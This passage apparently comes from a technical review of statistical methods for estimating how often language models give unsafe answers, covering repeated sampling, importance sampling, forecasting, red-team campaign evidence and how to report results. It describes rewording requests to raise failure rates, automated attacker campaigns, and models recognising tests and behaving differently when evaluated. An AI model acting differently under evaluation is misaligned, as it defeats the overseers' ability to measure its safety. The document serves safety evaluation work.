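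In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) applied a hierarchical model to security tests. They ran four sets of adversarial prompts 25 times each on two small open models, then grouped prompts with similar meanings and assumed that all prompts in a group had the same success rate. This reduced errors in predicting held-out results by 4 to 73 percent. They also found that treating every prompt as independent can overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

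Some of their overall rates changed too, in one case from 31 to about 26 percent. Part of that change probably comes from the weights, because their model counts every group equally, however many prompts it has. The model also pools completely within each group, so the group's average would hide a prompt that behaves very differently from the rest.

*SureMap* (2024) shows that organizations testing the same model on their own data can improve their estimates for small groups by using one another's summary statistics. Evaluators of hazard topics could likewise share failure counts for each stratum without revealing any dangerous prompts.

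Pooling can guide how tests are allocated without affecting the reported failure rates. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a hierarchical model only to decide how many times to repeat each task after a pilot. The model gives a task with no pilot failures a positive estimated variance, whereas naive Neyman allocation would estimate zero variance and assign the task no further runs. The final score combines each task's own results using weights fixed in advance, so a bad prior can waste tests without biasing the score.

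Compared with repeating every task equally, this reduced the variance by an average of 12.8 percent with eight attempts per task and 33.6 percent with 64, across 107 combinations of model and benchmark in mathematics, science and coding. Separate priors for each task, tuned with hindsight, reduced it by 10.4 and 33.0 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from having a sensible prior at all, and sharing information between tasks added only a little.

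## Failures that appear only when a request is repeated

Most of the estimates so far need only one answer to each request, but a model can refuse a request once and help with it the next time. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each time of helping with a request it should refuse, a single test will almost certainly miss the failure. But if users send that request 10,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. An evaluator would need about 30,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

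### What a few answers miss

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, compared shallow and deep testing of four models on about 225 prompts from AIR-Bench's categories. The shallow test collected three answers to each prompt at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. For 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers was a failure. The deep test collected 100 answers per prompt at temperature zero and 50 or 20 at higher temperatures. Many prompts that had produced no failures in the shallow test produced occasional failures in the deep one, and models with similar shallow scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized after about 20 to 50 answers.

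Shallow testing, which collects only a few answers per prompt, underestimates how many prompts can fail, but its estimate of the failure rate per answer is still right on average. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts, first with five answers each and then with 150. The failure rate per answer barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing underestimates how often models fail is therefore true only of some measures.

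*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three answers per prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict from 20 answers on 92.5 percent of prompts, and it took three answers to reach 95 percent. But the majority verdict is a poor way to detect rare failures, because a prompt that draws unsafe answers nine times in 20 still counts as safe.

The largest increases come from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five small open models 10,000 times. The table compares the results with a single answer built by choosing the model's most likely word at each step.

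| Model | Requests that failed with one answer | Requests that failed at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these failures could be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, 63 percent of requests that always get safe answers will show at least one apparent failure in 10,000 tries. Experts should therefore check the flagged answers, especially when a request has only one or two.

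### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Few evaluators can afford 10,000 answers to every request. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which means drawing from a distribution where the rare event is common and then correcting for having done so. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect k answers from the copy, and calculate

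failure probability = (1/k) Σ hᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model writes exactly that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the same probability for the altered copy. The ratio p/q serves the same purpose as the weights for oversampled strata.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 answers and the copy fails half the time. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 answers the copy should produce about 250 failures, whose weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably produce no failures.

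The estimate is unbiased only if the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's word probabilities into the copy's. They also use a tenth of the requests to choose settings for the copy that keep the weights from varying too much.

With 1,000 answers per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 directly sampled answers. Across all tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, since a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only once on average in 10,000 directly sampled answers. One reported probability, about 5 in a trillion, is too low to confirm by direct sampling.

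The method also requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), so an outside evaluator can't apply it to a closed model without the developer's help.

Angell and colleagues then had Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past any safeguard. Grok 3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. The rewording changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5 7B's estimated probability of failure was 0.02 percent in the original wording and 45 percent in the worst of the 25 rewordings. A very precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the request in general.

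### Forecasting the worst request

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst request will be among the many more that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each test request.
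2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

According to the theory, the line should be roughly straight for many kinds of distribution. In the invented example below, the evaluator measured the first two rows and read the other two off the line. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

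| Number of requests | Highest failure probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error on a logarithmic scale was still about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have had much larger errors. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

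Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. This understates the real failure probability, because a model can give the same help in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50 percent.

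Forecasting takes much more compute with sampling. Only the ten highest scores affect the forecast, so Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on requests that are unlikely to score that high. Importance sampling could also supply the probabilities for step 1.

### How many times a user can ask

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate how many times someone can send a request before the first unsafe answer. They use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Safety tests usually end before some requests have produced an unsafe answer, just as medical studies usually end while some patients are still alive. If a request has produced 500 answers, all safe, the method uses the fact that the first unsafe answer would take more than 500 attempts, even though the exact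 number is unknown.

A statistical model first predicts from the text of a request how many answers it will take to get an unsafe one. The evaluator then uses a separate set of requests to adjust these predictions into lower bounds, aiming for the first unsafe answer to come no earlier than the bound for 90 percent of new requests. If each answer to a request independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe, the ideal bound is about 1,050 answers, because 0.9999^1,050 is about 0.9, while the average wait is 10,000 answers.

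Checking a high bound takes many answers, so the evaluator checks only a random selection of requests and weights the results. Davidov and colleagues choose the selection probabilities that keep the average weight as low as the budget allows. Each probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers the request needs, up to a maximum of 1. A request that needs 100 times as many answers therefore has a tenth of the chance of selection. They also limit the number of answers per request so that no single weight becomes too large.

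The experiment used 99,442 sentence openings, for which Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions in total. A classifier judged whether each completion was toxic. The bounds held for close to 90 percent of requests at every budget. A naive method that ignored the request when deciding how many completions to collect gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The guarantee holds even if later answers to a request depend on earlier ones, as they might when a user keeps asking for a new version. But the evaluator must set the number of tries for each request before seeing its results, and the test requests and future requests must come from the same population.

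The main weakness for obscure topics is that the 90 percent figure is an average over all requests. If 1 percent of requests concern obscure topics, the method could meet its target even if the bound were too high for every one of them. Davidov and colleagues also warn against assuming that the guarantee holds for a group of requests selected for their especially high or low bounds.

### Two newer ways to estimate the probability

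Importance sampling depends on finding a good altered copy of the model, and each copy suits only one definition of harm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by sampling only from the original model. The method pauses many answers partway through, groups them by how likely they seem to end in a failure, and generates extra continuations for the groups that seem more likely to fail.

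Suppose the evaluator pauses 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look like the start of harmful help. The evaluator continues those two 50 times in total, dividing their combined weight of 0.02 equally so that each continuation has a weight of 0.0004. The other 98 answers share the remaining 50 continuations. If five continuations of the two suspicious answers end as failures and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 percent. Poorly chosen groups make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

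In one test, a small model wrote about 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000, an estimate based on about a million direct samples. The best versions of the new method averaged within 5 percent of that estimate, while importance sampling averaged 35 percent above it. These differences are weak evidence of which method is more accurate, because the direct estimate is based on only about 13 toxic stories and could easily be off by a quarter. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the probability itself. By the researchers' own measure, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

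The evidence is stronger for reusing samples. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity in another story test, the direct estimate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. The best versions of their method gave 28.5 to 29.5 using existing samples, but importance sampling gave only 12.1 because its copy had rarely produced the newly included stories. If a developer tightens a policy, an evaluator could therefore regrade old answers instead of collecting new ones. The best versions still need access to the model's internal signals to form the groups.

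Importance sampling can also go wrong when the altered copy fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz address this for models that have had extra safety training in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). They use the difference between an earlier and a later version of a model to define a series of versions that fail increasingly often. They measure the failure rate of one version that fails often, then extrapolate back to the version they care about.

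For example, if 10 percent of answers fail at that point and the rate falls tenfold with each step back, the failure rate after four steps will be 1 in 100,000. The evaluator can find the slope from a single point, because the word probabilities of each failed answer show how much rarer that answer becomes with each step. The method also uses unlabelled answers to choose where in the series to measure, which saves labels for the final batch.

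The method was tested on insecure code written by versions of Qwen3 8B. With about 1,000 labelled answers per batch, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct measurements, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. In one case, the altered version never wrote the programs that made up the real failures. Importance sampling then gave an estimate of about 1 percent of the true rate, while extrapolation gave one that was 31 percent too high.

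Extrapolation is less accurate when the logarithm of the failure rate doesn't fall in a straight line, and in another case its estimate was five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore check it against an importance-sampling estimate calculated from the same batch. A large gap between the two estimates is a good reason to collect more answers. All these tests used short pieces of code and one small model, so they don't show how well the method works for long answers about hazardous subjects.

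### More topics or more repeats

For estimating the failure rate per answer, new requests are usually worth more than repeats. If the evaluator tests k requests with n answers each, the variance of the estimated rate is (B + V/n)/k. B is the variance of the failure probability between requests, and V is the average variance between answers to the same request. Repeats reduce only the second part. If adding a request costs C times as much as collecting one answer, the best number of answers per request is

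n = √(C × V/B)

A pilot with two answers per request is enough to estimate V, which is half the share of pairs that disagree. If 5 percent of answers are failures and 4 percent of pairs disagree, V is 0.02, and B, the total variance minus V, is 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.0275. If each new request costs 20 times as much as an answer because a specialist has to write it, the evaluator should collect about four answers per request. If a request and an answer cost the same, one answer per request is best. New requests should cover new topics where possible, since requests on the same topic tend to fail together.

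Evaluators have to repeat a prompt to find out what a persistent user could get. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation* used five answers per prompt to predict which prompts that had not yet failed would fail in a longer test. Following up the top-ranked 10 percent found 25.4 percent of these hidden failures for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7 percent for Gemma 3n E4B, compared with about 10 percent for a random selection of the same size. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed did nearly as well. This kind of ranking could easily overlook an isolated obscure topic, because there are few similar prompts to learn from.

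The evaluator should therefore choose some of the repeated requests at random. With 10,000 answers to collect, a reasonable plan might use 7,000 to cover as many topics as possible, 1,500 to repeat the highest-ranked requests, and 1,500 to repeat 30 random requests 50 times each. If none of the 30 random requests fails, they alone give an upper bound of 9.5 percent on the share of requests that would fail at least once in 50 tries.

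### Why repeats can't make up for a missing topic

Collecting 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 requests about well-known dangers produces 10 million answers but no evidence about other topics. Forecasts also apply only to the population that the test requests came from. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers may change what they ask in response to the model.

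Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the highest failure probability among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict failures on new wordings of familiar requests, which is much easier than predicting failures on new topics.

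When a method generates its own requests, its estimates also depend on where those requests come from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a separate language model to define a random distribution of prompts, then estimated how often the tested models gave extremely long or repetitive answers. The probabilities changed substantially when a different model defined the prompts, and they caution that the results do not estimate how common the behavior is in real use. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, likewise recalibrated their estimator before applying it to attacks of a different style.

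Even a topic that belongs to the population can be too rare to affect the forecast. If one request in 10,000 concerns an obscure hazard, a random test of 1,000 requests has a 90 percent chance of containing none. The line would then be fitted to ten highest scores that all came from other topics. Among 100,000 requests after release, about ten would concern the obscure hazard. If the model failed on 20 percent of those, users would get about two dangerous answers that the forecast could not have accounted for.

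If the topic is already on the list, an evaluator can oversample it and forecast its stratum separately. This requires a fairly large number of requests on the topic, because the method assumes the ten highest scores are extreme. In a stratum of only 20 requests, they would be the top half.

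## What a finished test supports, and how to report it

An upper bound shows which failure rates a test has ruled out, but an evaluator also has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify releasing a model. Kaur bases that decision on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result would be under two different failure rates.

### How much a clean result should change minds

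If the higher rate is p₁ and the lower rate is p₀, the likelihood ratio for n independent prompts with no failures is

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely under both rates, so it favors neither. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the result favors the lower rate.

Suppose a model's failure rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 percent, and it gives safe answers to all 520 prompts in AdvBench. The chance of this result is 59 percent at the higher rate and 77 percent at the lower one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who considered both rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a 44 percent chance. If the two possible rates were 1 and 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate would fall from 50 to 7 percent.

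The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for several claims. In the rows about odds, the lower rate is half the higher one.

| What a clean result would do | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give a model with the higher rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
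| Cut the odds 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 needed for a rate of 1 percent, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1 percent. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms and several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, her own table puts the shortfall in the second row at 14-fold for the largest suite and 120-fold for the smallest. (One suite measures excessive refusals and another uses multiple-choice questions, so only their sizes are comparable.)

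Obscure topics need far fewer tests if the evaluator samples them separately. In the invented test from the start, obscure topics make up 1 percent of requests and the model fails on 20 percent of those. If the model handled 20 prompts on obscure topics without a failure, the odds that its failure rate on them is 20 percent rather than 10 percent would fall tenfold. A random sample of all hazardous requests would need about 2,300 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence, because only about 23 of them would be on obscure topics.

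Seeing only one failure in a test can be evidence that a model has the lower of two possible failure rates. In a test of 520 prompts, a model with a 1 percent failure rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5 percent rate about three times. Exactly one failure is therefore less likely at the higher rate, by a ratio of 0.15. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, one failure is more likely at the higher rate, by a ratio of 1.54. Whichever rate the result favors, a failure that the evaluator can reproduce proves that the model is able to give that kind of help, however many safe answers it also gives.

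### Comparing two models

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes many more prompts than putting a bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. That chance, called the test's power, is 23 percent with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 59 percent with the 2,100 items of the largest suite. A two-sided test needs about 4,700 prompts per model for 80 percent power.

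Suppose an old model fails on three of 520 prompts and a new one fails on none. The upper bound on the new model's failure rate is 0.57 percent, but the result is weak evidence of an improvement. If both models were equally safe, all three failures would come from the old one about one time in eight.

Kaur's figures apply when each model gets its own random prompts. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because prompts on which they behave alike no longer add noise. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed, about 1,350 prompts would be enough.

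OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found only two statistically significant changes from GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of turns, and forbidden responses about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. Reliably detecting a rise as small as the one in sexual content takes roughly 185,000 turns per model. OpenAI also used a lenient 10 percent significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

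### When testers adapt their prompts

If a red-teamer sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent repeat has to start again with a different operator or random seed.

For campaigns, q₁ is the chance of finding a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ is the chance of finding one in a model with an acceptable level of risk. A campaign that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign with a q₁ of 90 percent and a q₀ of 10 percent, which has a ratio of 0.11. Matching that with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if the unsafe model's failure rate were 0.1 percent and the acceptable model's were 0.05 percent. If q₀ were 85 percent, the ratio would be 0.67, and even five clean campaigns would be slightly weaker evidence than one with a q₀ of 10 percent. If q₀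 were also 90 percent, finding nothing would provide no evidence.

A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a campaign informative. The evaluator has to measure q₁ on a positive control, a model known to give the dangerous help, and estimate q₀ or at least put an upper limit on it. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

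When a test targets obscure topics, its positive control should be a model that fails only on those topics. A campaign might nearly always find failures in a model with weak safety training, but miss them in a model that is careful about everything except a few little-known compounds.

Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes several testing campaigns. One outside company, Trajectory Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours and found no universal way past its cybersecurity safeguards. That was a serious effort, but it amounts to far fewer than 6,500 independent trials. Another company, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information on none of the harmful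 queries and two of the dual-use ones. Readers would need its success rate against a model with weaker safeguards to judge how reassuring that result is.

### Weak points in the argument

Kaur has to assume the failure rates in her calculations. She acknowledges that published estimates for leading models are sparse, and there are none for a topic that nobody has tested. An evaluator should therefore report the likelihood ratio for several pairs of assumed rates.

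Considering only two possible failure rates can also make a test look less informative than it is. Suppose the rate could be 1, 0.1 or 0.05 percent, each with a one in three chance. After 520 clean prompts, the chance that it is 1 percent falls to 0.4 percent, while the chance that it is 0.1 percent rises to 43 percent. The test almost rules out the 1 percent rate but does little to distinguish between the other two rates.

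The sample sizes in the table also assume that prompts are independent. If AdvBench's 520 prompts covered 26 topics with 20 prompts each, and the correlation within topics were 0.2, a clean result would give a likelihood ratio of 0.37 instead of 0.07 for a failure rate of 1 percent against 0.5 percent. Cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold would take about 1,220 prompts instead of 458. Kaur's table doesn't correct for correlation within topics.

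She also treats 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could run. With that many, a clean result can halve the odds only for failure rates above about 1.4 in 100,000. The limit is a judgment about what is practical. Angell and colleagues collected far more answers than that from each model, but only by repeating the same few hundred requests. It is much harder to write that many requests on new topics and have experts judge the answers.

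The most serious weakness is that test prompts may not resemble what the model receives in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 or 0.19, depending on the method, but the average between benchmark prompts and real queries was only about 0.06. Kaur points out that this is weak evidence about attackers, because the queries came from ordinary use and no large public collection of real attacks exists.

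Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this recognition influencing a choice in 43 percent of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. If a model refuses more often during tests, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

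### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard

The evidence required for a release depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Release has the lower expected cost if the odds after the test are no more than 1/L. Those odds are O times the likelihood ratio, so the ratio has to be at most

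1 / (L × O)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the starting odds are even, the ratio must be at most 0.01. That takes 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts, and 92,097 if it fails on one in 10,000.

The number of prompts needed grows slowly with how bad a mistake is. If an unsafe release were 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the evaluator would need 1,829 clean prompts instead of 915 for a failure rate of 1 percent. The failure rate matters much more, since a rate 100 times lower requires about 100 times as many prompts.

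The starting odds are the easiest part to abuse. A developer who starts by assuming a 10 percent chance that the model is unsafe needs only 478 clean prompts, compared with 915 for a developer who starts at 50 percent. Evaluators should state L and O before testing and publish both.

### When no feasible test is enough

If the failure rate that matters is too low to test, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of a larger benchmark. One option is to use a stricter judge that also flags partial help. These milder failures are more common, so counting them can raise the rate enough to measure. The evaluator then has to assume that a model that rarely gives partial help also rarely gives complete help.

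A developer can also reduce the risk without measuring the failure rate precisely. A classifier that blocks a whole field is especially useful for obscure topics because it doesn't have to recognize each hazard topic within the field. However, it also blocks legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic set them cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests, and they activated in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that two months later the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

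Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns after an answer or across several conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines it with refusal training and classifiers, and is stricter with accounts that seem riskier. The GPT-5.6 system card argues for such layers because severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and a safeguard could interrupt any of them. This argument is persuasive for a long project, but monitoring may come too late when one answer supplies the missing piece. A monitor developed around well-known dangers could also overlook the same obscure topics as the model.

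Restricting access reduces the number of dangerous requests rather than the failure rate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. If restrictions cut dangerous requests from a million to a thousand, the expected number of failures falls a thousandfold, provided the remaining users don't ask for more dangerous things.

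These measures need a common argument that connects them to the risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe one in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. In their example, a hypothetical developer has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses that estimate in a model of how much the AI assistant would help people cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this work as a way to connect test results to decisions. For obscure topics, the accuracy of the estimate depends on which subjects the red-teamers choose. If getting dangerous help takes weeks on a famous topic and minutes on an obscure one, an estimate based on the famous topic will greatly understate the risk.

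### A table for reporting results

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for each category of harm, including the trial unit, the number of failures and the likelihood ratio. It has no field for the judge's accuracy, the source of the topics or the category's weight in an overall rate. The invented table below is shorter and includes all three.

| Stratum | Source of topics | Topics | Prompts | Failures | Share of failures the judge catches | Upper bound | Weight |
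|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known dangers | Company policies | 100 | 500 | 0 | 95% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Specialist topics | Regulations | 100 | 500 | 25 | 90% | 7.9% | 7% |
| Obscure chemistry | Regulations and 20 experts | 100 | 500 | 100 | 70% | 34% | 2% |
| Obscure physics | Regulations | Not tested | 0 | – | – | 100% | 1% |

Experts have confirmed every failure in the table, and the bounds allow for failures that the judge missed. The bounds assume that the within-topic correlation is 0.2 and that the judge's miss rate is known exactly.

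After correction for missed failures, the three tested strata add about 0.96 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Obscure physics makes up 1 percent of requests and could add anywhere from 0 to 1 point, which at the high end would roughly double the total. Readers would not see this if the table left out its last row.

Notes below the table should give the model version, the policy, whether classifiers were on, the number of answers per prompt, the stopping rule, the refusal rate on harmless twins, and the date of the traffic data behind the weights. Yu and colleagues recommend calling a result an observed frequency or sample proportion instead of a probability, since a test measures resistance to particular prompts.

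### What developers and official evaluators ask readers to accept

Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers, dated 2023 to 2025. She found only one rate of harmful answers reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the documents reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated.

The 2026 system cards contain some of what a reader needs. For harmful requests, Anthropic reports a single harmless-response rate for 16 policy areas and seven languages combined. The core model behind Fable 5.1 scored 94.67 percent (±0.73 points), and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34 percent. The results table omits the number of prompts.

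Anthropic attributes most of this gap to illegal substances, the subject on which Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time in April, but gives no separate rate for them. If each of the 16 areas had equal weight, the newer model's failure rate on illegal substances would have to be at least 13 points higher than Opus 5's. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict and flagged many answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. With the instructions used in its consumer app, the harmless-response rate was 99.53 percent.

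The GPT-6 Astra system card gives separate scores for broad categories and includes 95 percent confidence intervals for a fixed set of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half the prompts in each of those tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps check whether the training generalizes. A later note on the alignment tests adds that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. These are good practices, but the categories are much broader than hazard topics.

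The UK AI Security Institute asks developers for a full argument that their safeguards are sufficient. Its five steps are:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including limits on access and measures to keep them effective.
3. Collect evidence, with outside organizations gathering or assessing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
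5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let outsiders review that explanation.

The institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template for developers. The five steps themselves set no sample sizes or confidence bounds, so a developer could follow them all and still publish only an average. A table by stratum would fit into the third step, and a list of untested strata to test next would fit into the fourth.

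### Publishing results without guiding attackers

A detailed table could direct attackers to the topics where a model fails. Suppose a frame has 24 strata with 300 topics each, and the model's only weaknesses are five topics in one stratum. An attacker who tried topics at random would need about 1,200 attempts on average to find one. If the developer published the failure rate for each stratum, the attacker would need about 50. (This assumes that one request is enough to expose a weak topic and that the attacker doesn't care which topic it is.)

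Secrecy also has drawbacks. Other developers may have the same weakness, as nearly all the models in SoSBench did in pharmacology. Outside researchers can't check a claim of safety if they see only an average, and a developer can use security as an excuse to withhold an embarrassing result.

The best compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. Independent evaluators should get the full list of topics, the prompts and the answers under controlled access. Other developers should get the names of weak topics privately and promptly. The public table can use broad strata, and the developer can delay publishing the rate for a weak stratum until it has fixed the problem and retested with new prompts. Publication still needs a deadline, since some problems may never be fully fixed.

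The AI Security Institute suggests a similar approach, in which outside reviewers see the full justification and the public sees a version that may be redacted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers have some idea of what is missing. A developer that withholds the names of weak or untested strata should still publish how many there are and their combined weight. Those two numbers would help readers judge an overall failure rate but give an attacker almost no help in choosing a topic.
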